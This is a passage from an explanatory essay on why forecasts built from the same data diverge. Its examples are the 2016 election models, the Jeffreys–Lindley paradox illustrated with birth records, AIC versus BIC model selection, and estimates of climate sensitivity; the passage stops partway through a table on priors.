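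With a standard deviation of 5.3 points, her lead is 0.57 standard deviations, and she wins 71% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 1.3 points makes the same lead 2.3 standard deviations and raises her chance of winning to 99%. Changing only the standard deviation can reproduce all four published forecasts.

| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Standard deviation that gives this chance with a 3-point lead |
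|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 5.3 points |
| The New York Times | 85% | 2.9 points |
| HuffPost | 98% | 1.4 points |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1.3 points |

The real models worked state by state, so the forecasters did not use these error sizes. But the example shows why more polls would not have settled the argument. As Silver told On the Media, a hundred polls showing a three-point lead still show just a three-point lead. Averaging many polls removes most of the error from interviewing only a sample of voters, but it does not remove an error that most pollsters share, such as reaching too few of one candidate's supporters.

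### Whether the states go wrong together

Clinton's lead in the electoral vote depended on Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Suppose she had a 25% chance of losing each of three such states and needed only one of them to win. Her chance of losing the election then depends on how strongly the polling errors in the three states are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%. If they always move together, she loses either all three states or none, so the chance is 25%. If the errors are bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 7%.

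*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) changed the random errors in similar states from independent to correlated in a model of the 2016 race, while keeping the polls the same. Trump's chance of winning rose by a factor of about four. The researchers later found that an indexing mistake had made them correlate the wrong states. Correcting it gave similar results, which suggests that the increase came from having some shared error, regardless of exactly which states shared it.

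The forecasters also made different assumptions about how strongly states move together. *As Clinton-Trump Race Tightens, Here's How Forecast Models Differ* (The New York Times, September 2016) reported that states moved together strongly in FiveThirtyEight's model, much less in Wang's, and to an intermediate degree in the Times' own.

To get down to 71%, a forecaster had to believe both that errors could be large and that states shared them. HuffPost's model also correlated the states in its 10 million simulated elections, but a few days before the vote it gave Clinton at least a 90% chance in each of a group of states worth 302 electoral votes. Even if the results in those states had been perfectly correlated, she would have won them all, and therefore the election, at least 90% of the time.

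The polls were wrong in just this way. Linzer's averages had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan. Trump won all five, which together had 90 electoral votes. Across all the states, his margin was on average 5 points better than in the polls.

Past elections provide little data for estimating such correlations, because fifty states form 1,225 pairs and a presidential election comes only once every four years. The modellers who built The Economist's 2020 forecast recalled in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) that they had nowhere near enough data to estimate the correlations empirically and had to make strong assumptions. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) shows the effect of such assumptions by adding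 the same bias to all the 2016 polls and rerunning a forecasting model. Every state's forecast moved in the same direction, but the forecasts moved relatively little in states whose political and economic background favoured the Democrats. The model had no information about the bias, so its prior assumptions determined how it responded.

### Wang's error assumption

Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* how he had reached a 98–99% probability of a Clinton win. He took the median poll in each state, combined the states, and calculated that all the polls would have to shift 2.6 points in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. He then had to judge how far the result might be from the polls. His method's typical error over the previous six presidential elections had been 0.6 points, and he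 assumed an error of less than one point for 2016.

Wang also showed that assuming an error of 1.1 points gave Clinton a 95% chance, and that his forecast became as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight's only with an error of about 5 points. He saw no precedent for a miss of that size across all the states against the front-runner. After an exchange with a critic, he accepted that 1.1 was more reasonable than his own figure, but he thought it improper to change the calculation so late. He also doubted that the change mattered much, because he ran the site to help activists decide where to put their effort, and at either 91% or 99% he would have sent them to the close Senate races.

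Silver measured polling error over a longer period. Paste's *Nate Silver’s Rationale on Trump is Inherently Misguided* (2016) quotes him as saying that he went back to 1972 to use all the available data and to include years such as 1980, when the late polls were badly off. Wang used polling since 1952 to estimate how far opinion could drift during a campaign, but he did not think the older elections were a good guide to the accuracy of final polls. This is mainly a difference in models, although someone who defines evidence as the set of relevant past cases could call it a difference in evidence.

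Wang's 2010 House forecast had suggested that his margins of error were too narrow. According to Quanta Magazine, he predicted that the Republicans would gain 53 seats, plus or minus 2, and they gained 63. But his final snapshots of the 2008 and 2012 presidential races had been close to the electoral vote, and Quanta's columnist saw no evidence for as much uncertainty as Silver allowed. The columnist advised readers to discard both men's forecasts as outliers and average the rest. Silver tweeted on November 5 that a forecast of 98% or 99% was "not defensible based on the empirical evidence" (Washington Monthly, 2016).

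On election night Grim apologised to Silver in a tweet, reprinted in Mediaite's *HuffPo Staffer Apologizes to Nate Silver* (2016), saying there had been far more uncertainty than HuffPost had allowed for. In *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote that he had misjudged the correlated error "by a factor of five" and that "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." In a December post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), he said that his assumption about this error had seemed minor when he set up the model. By his account, he had assumed an error of less than one point and FiveThirtyEight about four, although the two forecasts estimated very similar margins between the candidates.

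Wang used a *t*-distribution, a curve that makes very large misses more likely than a bell curve does. If we keep his curve and his 2.6-point lead but use an error of four points, Clinton's chance falls from about 99% to 72%, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's forecast. FiveThirtyEight had not published its code, so Wang may have worked out the four points from its published odds, which would make the close match unsurprising. Even so, changing the error is enough to lower his forecast that far. Wang wrote in a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium that, for 2020, he built in a minimum polling error of two points by editing one line of code.

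Jackson was more reluctant to blame the model. In her post-mortem for HuffPost, she wrote that its structure "wasn't the problem" and that the data had been wrong. Yet FiveThirtyEight had used much the same data and given Clinton a 71% chance of winning. A polling model has to account for how wrong its data might be. Jackson conceded as much later in the article, saying that she had trusted the polls too much and that Silver had been right about systematic errors.

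### What one result can say

Silver's forecast also made Clinton the favourite, so it is unclear how much credit he deserves. Bayes' theorem gives one way to measure it. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, and Wang gave him about 1%. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally before the election should afterwards give FiveThirtyEight a weight of 0.97. Against the New York Times, which gave Trump 15%, the same calculation yields only 0.66. The result therefore cast serious doubt on Wang's 99% forecast for Clinton, but it was little evidence on whether FiveThirtyEight's 71% was better than the Times's 85%.

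The rule also rewards luck. Someone who had given Trump a 95% chance on a hunch would now outweigh FiveThirtyEight by more than three to one. After the vote, Quanta's columnist remarked that only Trump had forecast the election correctly. If Clinton had won, the rule would have favoured Wang slightly (0.58 to 0.42), even though his assumption about polling error would have been no better founded. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) criticises judging an analysis by its result, a habit it finds even among statisticians.

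Scoring the states separately provides more evidence. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) calculated Brier scores for the forecasters' state probabilities. FiveThirtyEight scored best, and HuffPost and Daily Kos scored worst. Wang called 46 states correctly, more than anyone else, because he alone expected Trump to win North Carolina. But counting correct calls ignores how confident each call was, and these forecasters differed mainly in confidence. FiveThirtyEight and HuffPost each got five states wrong, but FiveThirtyEight's probabilities implied about five errors, while HuffPost's implied only about one.

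The fifty state results amount to far fewer than fifty independent tests of a forecast, because states can share a polling error. If one shared error tipped Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, a forecaster who allowed for it gets credit three times for one correct judgement. Comparing forecasts over more elections would help, but their rankings can change from one election to the next. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) compares two versions of one model over several elections. They made similar errors in the swing states in 2012 and 2016, but the extended version was much more accurate in 2020. From September of that year onward, its estimates of the swing-state margins were also more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's. The extended version had the advantage of being designed after those elections.

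Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to establish which forecasters are good at predicting them. A rough calculation supports them. If the favourite's true chance were 71% in every election, it would take about four elections on average for the results to favour a forecaster who always says 71% over one who always says 99% by 20 to 1. To favour 71% over 85% by the same ratio would take about 47 elections, or nearly 190 years.

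### Biden's chances in 2024

By the summer of 2024, Silver had left FiveThirtyEight, now called 538, and taken his model with him. The new 538 model gave President Joe Biden and Trump roughly even chances, although Biden was behind in the polls. Silver's model made Trump a clear favourite. The models differed mainly in the relative weight they gave to polls and to "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy and whether the president is running again.

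The weight a forecaster gives to the fundamentals and the polls can change the predicted winner. Suppose the fundamentals point to a 2-point win for the president and the polls to a 3-point defeat. A forecaster who puts 80% of the weight on the fundamentals expects a 1-point win, and one who puts 80% on the polls expects a 2-point defeat. Linzer's 2016 model, which used both, gave Clinton about a 35% chance in May. By July, her lead in the polls had raised this to 65%. Jackson deliberately left the fundamentals out.

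If the fundamentals and the polls count as two models, this was a dispute about model weights, and so about method. But the weights also depend on a factual question: how far the polls are likely to move before election day. The blog post *polling averages and political forecasts* (2024) points out that the answer varies with the elections one compares. Public opinion has been very stable in recent presidential campaigns, which favours trusting the polls early. A few decades ago it could swing widely, as in 1976, when Jimmy Carter once led by 30 points and won by about 2. Silver and Wang faced a similar choice in 2016, when they had to decide how many past elections to use in measuring polling error.

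The post also corrects a common criticism of 538. An article in Slate had said the model would become less favourable to Biden as the election approached, because it would gradually give the fundamentals less weight. That would happen only if the polls stayed where they were. A forecaster who trusts the fundamentals expects the polls to move towards them, so has no reason to expect the forecast to fall. Several more months of unchanged polls would therefore have been evidence against 538's view. Biden withdrew from the race on July 21, so neither forecast of his chances could be checked against an election result.

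## One set of birth records, two statistical verdicts

The election forecasters differed mainly in their models, but in a textbook example only the rule of inference differs. Storopoli (2023), in *Lindley's Paradox, or The consistency of Bayesian Thinking*, considers a city where 98,451 children were born, 49,581 of them boys (50.36%) and 48,870 girls. The question is whether the chance that a newborn there is a boy is exactly one half.

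Everyone in the example accepts the records and considers the same two models. Both models treat births as independent events with a constant chance of a boy. That chance is exactly 0.5 in one model and an unknown number between 0 and 1 in the other. Yet one standard rule leads a statistician to reject 0.5, while another leads to a 95% probability that 0.5 is correct.

### The significance test

A significance test starts from the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. Here the null is that the chance of a boy is exactly 0.5. The *p*-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the observed result. Many researchers reject the null when *p* is below 0.05.

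If the chance is 0.5, the expected number of boys is half of 98,451, or 49,225.5. The standard deviation of the count is √(98,451 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 156.9. The city had 355.5 more boys than expected, which is 2.27 standard deviations. The probability of a surplus at least this large is 0.0117. An equally large shortage of boys would have been just as surprising, so the usual two-sided test doubles this figure and gives *p* = 0.0235. That is below 0.05, so the statistician rejects the hypothesis that the chance is 0.5.

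### The Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian compares how well each model predicted the count. Suppose each model starts with a prior probability of 0.5. The model with the unknown chance also needs a prior for that chance, and Storopoli uses a uniform one, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If the chance that a baby is a boy is exactly one half, the probability of exactly 49,581 boys in 98,451 births is about 0.000195. The other model puts a uniform prior on that chance, which makes every count from 0 to 98,451 equally likely, so the probability is 1/98,452, or about 0.0000102. Both numbers are tiny because any exact count is improbable, but the first is 19.2 times as large. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the probability that the chance is exactly one half becomes 19.2 / (19.2 + 1), or 0.95.

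The losing model includes values that predict the count better than one half does. A chance of 0.5036 makes the count 13 times as likely. But a Bayesian has to average over the whole prior and may not pick that value after seeing the data. Only chances between about 0.500 and 0.507 predict the count better than one half, and the uniform prior gives them 0.7% of the probability. Under values such as 0.3 or 0.6, the observed count is practically impossible.

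The two rules also lead to different forecasts. Someone who rejects the model in which boys and girls are equally likely, and relies on the observed share instead, expects 50,361 boys in the next 100,000 births. A Bayesian who averages the two models expects about 50,018. The test doesn't assign weights to the models, so using it to choose one in effect gives the rejected model a weight of zero.

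### Why the verdicts part as samples grow

*A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) showed that such conflicts are bound to occur in large samples. For any significance level, there is a sample size at which a result can be just significant while the null has a high posterior probability. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) documents that the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had derived the same conflict by 1935, which is why the paradox is now named after both men.

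A formula that Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, derives shows where the conflict comes from:

*Bayes factor for the null ∝ (width of the prior / measurement error) × exp(−z²/2)*

Here *z* is the distance between the estimate and the null in standard errors. The *p*-value depends only on *z*. The Bayes factor also depends on the measurement error, which is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. For the births, the Bayes factor is about 0.8 × √*n* × exp(−*z*²/2). If *z* stays at 2.27 as *n* grows, *p* stays at 0.0235, but the support for one half keeps rising.

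| Births | Share of boys that gives *p* = 0.0235 | Bayesian probability of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 53.6% | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 51.1% | 0.86 |
| 98,451 | 50.36% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.11% | 0.98 |

In a large sample, a barely significant result lies very close to one half. As the sample grows, fewer of the alternative values can account for such a result, so the alternative fits worse on average, while the null fits as well as before.

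Wagenmakers and Ly adapt an example from the statistician Jack Good that makes this plausible without a spread-out prior. A bag contains ten balls, each white or black, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone draws a ball 19,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets white 9,690 times, or 51%. The *p*-value is about 0.006, so a significance test rejects that hypothesis. But the nearest alternative above five is six white balls, which would give about 60% white and fits the draws far worse.

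The two verdicts conflict only when the sample falls near the edge of significance. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, objects that *z* does not stay fixed as real data accumulate. If the null is false, *z* grows without limit, and both rules eventually reject it. In the birth example, if the share of boys stayed at 50.36% in a sample four times as large, *z* would double to 4.5, and the Bayesian probability that the true share is one half would drop from 0.95 to about 0.02. More birth records could therefore settle this dispute.

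### Do the two procedures answer different questions?

One reply to the paradox is that the two results don't contradict each other. The *p*-value is a probability of data, assuming the null is true, while the posterior is a probability of the null, given the data and an alternative. A proportion of one half can explain the count poorly and still explain it much better than most other values do.

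Cousins calls this resolution trivial, because it leaves scientists with two hypothesis tests that can give opposite results on the same data. A forecaster still has to give one number for the next 100,000 births. But the resolution does rule out the common misreading that *p* = 0.0235 means the hypothesis of one half has only a 2.35% chance of being true.

Statisticians can also reduce the conflict by demanding a smaller *p*-value in larger samples, as Jeffreys suggested in 1938. In the birth example, the Bayes factor favours the alternative only when *z* exceeds √(ln *n* − 0.45), which is 3.3 for this city and corresponds to a significance level of about 0.0009 instead of 0.05. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) similarly derives that the threshold minimising the expected loss from errors grows in proportion to √(log *n*). On this account, the paradox arises because researchers habitually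 hold the significance level fixed, which the theory of testing does not require.

### How much the prior matters

Other critics blame the uniform prior, which makes a city where 90% of newborns are boys as plausible as one where 51% are. If the prior is instead uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, the Bayes factor reverses, and the probability of one half falls from 0.95 to 0.28. The reversal happens at a range of about 0.474 to 0.526, with wider ranges favouring one half and narrower ones favouring the alternative. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that such a turning point follows from the mathematics of the Bayes factor. Bayesians can reach opposite conclusions from the same data by choosing priors of different widths, whereas all statisticians who run the same test on those data get the same *p*-value. Priors similarly influence estimates of how much the climate will warm.

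The usual defence is that a vague hypothesis should be penalised. One that allows every value from 0 to 1 can fit almost any result, so a good fit at its best value should count for less. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett proposed narrowing the prior as the sample grows, on the grounds that people collect large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the alternative would then increasingly resemble the null, so no amount of data could strongly support the null. They add that sample size often reflects funding or convenience.

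This dependence makes the example a slightly less pure case of a difference in method. Two Bayesians who choose different prior ranges are using different versions of the second model. The significance tester differs from both in method, because the test does not use that prior.

### When an exact value is credible

The Bayesian result also depends on assigning half of the prior probability to the chance of a boy being exactly 0.5. This is hard to defend, because about 105 boys are born worldwide for every 100 girls. If a Bayesian used only the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the chance of a boy is one half or less would be about 0.0117. This matches the one-sided *p*-value, so most of the conflict would disappear.

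Many statisticians think this is normally the case. Cousins quotes one of them, Joseph Kadane, who had searched for about 15 years for an exact null he could seriously believe and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer. But Cousins adds that physicists routinely believe in exact values, such as zero for the photon's mass. Lindley gives an example from genetics. Most pairs of genes are on different chromosomes and are inherited independently, so the parameter that measures their linkage has one exact value.

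The null also doesn't have to be exact. If we replace it with a chance anywhere between 0.499 and 0.501, its Bayesian probability given the births is still 0.96. But the forecaster needs a good reason to expect a value very close to the null, and that reason has to come from outside the birth records.

### The same split over dark energy

Cosmologists face a similar conflict over dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In the standard model, the density of dark energy is constant, while a rival model with two more parameters lets it change over time. The collaboration that runs the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies, combined its data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background and found that together they favored the rival model at 3.1 standard deviations, or a *p*-value of about 0.002.

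Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, calculated a Bayes factor of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the standard model for the same combination, using the collaboration's prior ranges for dark energy. They attribute the difference to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Another standard way of processing the microwave data gave about 1.6 to 1 against the standard model, so the Bayesian result is close to a tie.

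When Ong and colleagues added a catalogue of exploding stars, the Bayes factor favoured changing dark energy by about 28 to 1. With a recalibrated version of that catalogue, it favoured the standard model by about 1.3 to 1. The models and the method of inference were the same both times, so the recalibration accounts for the reversal.

### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

Forecasters often have to choose among many models, for example lines and curves of different complexity. A curve with an extra adjustable number, or parameter, fits past data at least as well as the simpler curve it extends, even if the extra parameter only captures noise. Two widely used criteria therefore add a penalty for complexity:

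*AIC = misfit + 2k*

*BIC = misfit + k × ln(n)*

AIC stands for the Akaike information criterion and BIC for the Bayesian information criterion. A lower score is better on both. The misfit is −2 times the natural logarithm of the highest likelihood the model can achieve on the data, *k* is the number of parameters, and *n* is the number of observations. With eight or more observations, ln(*n*) exceeds 2, so BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does.

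AIC and BIC disagree about the births. Treating the chance of a boy as unknown, rather than fixing it at one half, reduces the misfit by about 5.1 but adds one parameter. AIC's penalty for that parameter is 2, so it favours the unknown chance, while BIC's is ln(98,451), or 11.5, so it favours one half. BIC agrees with the Bayesian comparison because it approximates that comparison for large samples, and its ln(*n*) comes from the √*n* in the Bayes factor.

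In cosmology, *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) calculates that a rival model with two extra parameters must reduce the misfit by more than 4 to satisfy AIC, but by about 14 to 18 to satisfy BIC when there are 1,000 to 10,000 observations. With one large supernova catalogue added to the DESI and microwave data, the reduction was 10.7, which is between the two thresholds. Wu (2025), in *Comparison of dark energy models using late-universe observations*, also found that AIC strongly supported most of the alternative theories tested over the standard model, while BIC counted against them.

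Like stacking, cross-validation scores each model's predictions of data left out of the fit, but it uses the scores to choose one model instead of setting weights. It has no explicit penalty for extra parameters, but a needless parameter tends to make those predictions worse. When the forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, cross-validation usually chooses the same model as AIC in large samples.

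### A line and a parabola

Suppose someone has measured a quantity once a month for 100 months, with random errors of known standard deviation 1. The best-fitting straight line is 10 + 0.05*t*, where *t* is the month. The best-fitting parabola is that line minus 0.00024 × [(*t* − 50.5)² − 833.25], so it bends slightly downwards. Within the 100 months, the two never differ by more than 0.4.

| | Line | Parabola |
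|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 |
| Misfit | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| AIC | 102.0 | 100.8 |
| BIC | 107.2 | 108.6 |
| Value at month 100 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Forecast for month 200 | 20.0 | 14.8 |

AIC selects the parabola and BIC selects the line. The line keeps rising, while the parabola peaks at 15.3 around month 155 and then declines. Two forecasters with the same data and candidate models therefore disagree about whether the quantity will be growing or shrinking in month 200. Forecasters who extend different curves through measurements of AI progress face the same problem.

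The forecasts also differ in their uncertainty. The 95% range for the underlying value at month 200 is about 19 to 21 for the line, but 9 to 21 for the parabola. Averaging the curves with weights calculated from their scores narrows the gap between the two rules, but still gives 16.7 with AIC and 18.3 with BIC.

Cross-validation has the same problem. Predicting month 57 from data that include months 56 and 58 is a poor test of a forecast for month 200. A forecaster could hide the last 20 months instead, but that would only test forecasts up to 20 months ahead. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) develops a version of AIC for this kind of problem, and the model it selects can depend on the point to be predicted.

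### What the rules are for

BIC is designed to identify the true model. If that model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the data accumulate, a property called consistency. AIC is not consistent. If the straight line is exactly right, AIC will still choose the parabola about 16% of the time, however many months of data there are. BIC will choose the parabola 3% of the time with 100 months of data and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

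AIC and cross-validation are designed to select models that predict accurately. Including a slight bend may reduce the prediction error, but BIC is more likely to miss the bend. If the true curve had exactly the bend in the example, AIC would detect it in about 65% of samples of 100 months, and BIC in about 36%. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) describes the same trade-off for models that predict a series from its own past values. When none of the candidate models is exactly right, AIC's predictions become as good as the best candidate's, but BIC's do not.

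*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a proof by Yuhong Yang that, in regression, no selection rule can be consistent and also keep the worst-case prediction error shrinking at the fastest possible rate. Some methods partly combine these two advantages, but a forecaster must still decide which failure would be worse.

According to *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), the debate between the two criteria centres on whether the process behind the data belongs to a family of models with a fixed number of parameters. The 100 monthly readings cannot settle that question, because they are compatible with a straight line, a parabola and countless other curves that nobody has listed. They also cannot determine whether the forecaster should care more about finding the right curve or about keeping prediction errors small. A record of past forecasts might show which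 criterion has predicted better on similar series, but using that record to choose a criterion assumes that accurate prediction is the goal.

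## Climate sensitivity: how to weigh models that disagree

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount by which the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. In 1979, a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave the same range in 2013 and called it "likely", meaning that the true value had at least a 66% chance of lying inside it. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C and gave a "very likely" range of 2–5 °C. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still uses 2.5–4 °C as its reference range.

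The calculation behind the number is short. Doubled carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a push that climate scientists call a forcing. The planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space:

*sensitivity = forcing from doubled carbon dioxide / extra heat lost per degree of warming*

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, equals the extra heat the doubling traps divided by the extra heat the Earth loses per degree of warming. Scientists know the first quantity fairly well, but the second is harder to estimate because warming also changes water vapour, ice and clouds, which alter how much heat escapes. If the Earth loses an extra 1.6 watts per square metre for each degree, the sensitivity is 2.5 °C. Lowering that figure in equal steps to 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 raises the sensitivity to 3.1, 4.0 and 5.7 °C.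 The same error in heat loss therefore changes the estimate far more when sensitivity is high, which makes extreme warming hard to rule out.

### Recent warming and the last ice age

The most direct evidence is the warming that has already happened. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) uses a warming of 1.03 °C since the 19th century and an energy imbalance of 0.6 watts per square metre, meaning that the Earth still takes in more heat than it loses. Subtracting the imbalance from the forcing and dividing the result by the warming gives the extra heat lost per degree. But the forcing is very uncertain, with a median of 1.83 watts per square metre and a 90% range from about zero to 2.71.

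| Net forcing so far (watts per square metre) | Sensitivity that fits the observed warming |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.6 °C |
| 1.8 | 3.4 °C |
| 1.4 | 5.2 °C |

Most of this uncertainty comes from aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Many of them come from burning fuel. They have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much. Hansen and Kharecha (2025) argue in *Global Warming Has Accelerated. Why?* that if aerosol cooling had stayed constant in recent decades, a sensitivity of about 3 °C would explain the warming. They think the cooling grew, which made the net forcing smaller, so the sensitivity must be higher to produce the same warming.

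The last ice age offers a check on climate sensitivity that does not depend on modern pollution. About 21,000 years ago the planet was several degrees colder, with large ice sheets and less greenhouse gas. Marvel and Webb compare two sets of estimates for that period. A 2020 assessment by 25 scientists put the cooling at 5 °C and the forcing at −8.4 watts per square metre. A study led by Jessica Tierney in the same year put them at 6.1 °C and −6.8 watts per square metre. With the same simple energy-balance model and the same prior, the first pair gives a 90% range of 1.17–3.69 °C for the sensitivity and the second gives 2.61–4.72 °C.

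This swap test changes only the evidence, and the whole range moves by more than a degree. But the evidence itself comes partly from models. Tierney's temperature estimates combine chemical traces in sediments with a climate simulation, and Marvel and Webb warn that relying on a single simulation may have made the result too cold and too certain.

Researchers must also choose how to combine such studies. When Marvel and Webb pooled published estimates of ice-age cooling and allowed for differences between studies beyond random error, they got a 90% range of 4.8–5.9 °C. When they assumed that every study would give the same answer if done perfectly, the range was 4.5–4.8 °C.

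### Climate models and their clouds

Large climate models simulate the atmosphere and oceans on a grid. Many cloud processes are too small for the grid, so modellers approximate them. In CMIP6, the latest full generation of models, sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.6 °C of warming per doubling of CO2, according to *Important new paper challenges IPCC's claims about climate sensitivity* (2022), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says in Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* that about a fifth of the models have sensitivities of 5 °C or more.

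Clouds account for much of the increase at the top of the range. They cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, so a small change in their amount or in their mix of ice and liquid water can add to warming or reduce it. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) lists stronger cloud feedbacks and the treatment of aerosols as proposed causes of the higher values. These changes came with more detailed physics, so the hot models couldn't be dismissed as crude. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but note that in the meantime a single improvement can change how sensitive a model is. The models have not converged so far, and *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* reports that the spread in CMIP6 is wider than in the previous generation.

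### One vote per model

For years, climate scientists commonly averaged all the models and used their spread as the margin of error. With this "model democracy", nobody has to judge which models are best. But it treats the models as a random sample of possible climates, though they are just the ones the world's modelling centres happened to build. If several centres adopt the same cloud scheme, the average shifts without any new observation.

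Forecasters could instead give more weight to models that reproduce past warming, but a model can do so for the wrong reason. As the table above shows, a sensitivity of 5.2 °C with strong aerosol cooling fits the record as well as 2.6 °C with weak cooling. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that modellers may have chosen their aerosol forcing partly to match 20th-century warming, so a good fit to that warming is a weak test of sensitivity.

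In 2021 the IPCC stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible and used a broader set of tests. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists these as past climates, surface temperatures, ocean heat and models of physical processes. The IPCC judged that the hot models were likely to overestimate warming, and it published "assessed" warming estimates that combined simulations with these constraints.

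That solved the problem for global temperature but not for people who study its effects. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, Hausfather and his co-authors explain that studying local rainfall or daily heat extremes requires the output of whole simulations, which the assessed projections do not supply. Researchers who kept averaging every model therefore gave the hot ones a weight that the IPCC had withdrawn. Hausfather and his colleagues asked them to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they reproduce other evidence.

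Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to this in a letter to *Nature* entitled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. The paper *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* also defends keeping these simulations, as "what if" cases. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a simulation can be unlikely and still useful. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall may want to see an outcome that has a 5% chance of happening, provided that nobody treats the chance as 20%.

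### Combining separate lines of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity by combining three lines of evidence: the historical record, past climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation. They used climate models mainly to work out what evidence to expect at a given sensitivity, and did not count the models' own sensitivity values toward the estimate.

They also settled on one quantity to estimate, because vague definitions had made some earlier estimates look more contradictory than they were. They chose the warming projected from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, scaled to a doubling. This is slightly lower than the full equilibrium value.

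Bayes' theorem combines lines of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, even when they give different ranges. If one line shows that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, together they show that it is between 3 and 4 °C.

Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is safe only when their errors are independent. A second reading from a faulty thermometer, for example, doesn't correct the first. Sherwood and colleagues looked for shared errors and were worried by one, the "pattern effect". In recent decades the warm parts of the tropical oceans have warmed more than climate models predict, and this pattern favours clouds that reflect sunlight. If the pattern is temporary, the historical record makes the Earth look less sensitive than it is. In Marvel and Webb's calculation, allowing for the pattern raises the most likely sensitivity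 based on the historical record from about 2.6 to 4.0 °C. But if carbon dioxide itself causes the pattern, the historical and process evidence are both biased upwards. When Sherwood and colleagues included such a shared error in an estimate based on those two lines alone, the 90% range widened only from 2.2–6.9 to 2.1–7.4 °C.

With all the evidence included, the main calculation gave a median of 3.1 °C, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7 °C. The historical record was the strongest evidence against low values, and the ice age was the strongest against high ones. Converted to the full equilibrium value, the 90% range was 2.2–4.9 °C. That leaves less than a 5% chance of 5 °C or more, whereas weighting every CMIP6 model equally would suggest about 20%.

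The IPCC had much the same evidence a year later and reached a similar range, but it expressed only medium confidence in the upper end. According to Marvel and Webb, this was largely because not every line of evidence supported the same upper limit by itself. Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence differently and did not require each line to support the limit. They multiplied the likelihoods from the separate lines, which can exclude a value that no single line excludes.

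### How a prior makes a fat tail

In climate science, the choice of prior mostly affects the probability of very high warming, whereas changing the range of a flat prior could reverse the conclusion drawn from the birth records.

Many earlier studies used a prior that was uniform in sensitivity, which made 9–10 °C as likely as 3–4 °C before any evidence was considered. Sherwood and colleagues used a prior that was uniform in the strength of each feedback. Measured as heat lost per degree of warming, the interval from 3 to 4 °C spans 0.33 watts per square metre, while the interval from 9 to 10 °C spans only 0.04. Their prior therefore makes the 3–4 °C interval 7.5 times as likely as the 9–10 °C interval.

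A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Sherwood and colleagues summarise the process evidence as a bell curve for the heat lost per degree, with a mean of 1.30 watts and a standard deviation of 0.44. Suppose this were the only evidence and doubling carbon dioxide produced a forcing of exactly 4 watts.

| Prior | Chance that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C |
|---|---|
| Uniform in heat lost per degree | 7% |
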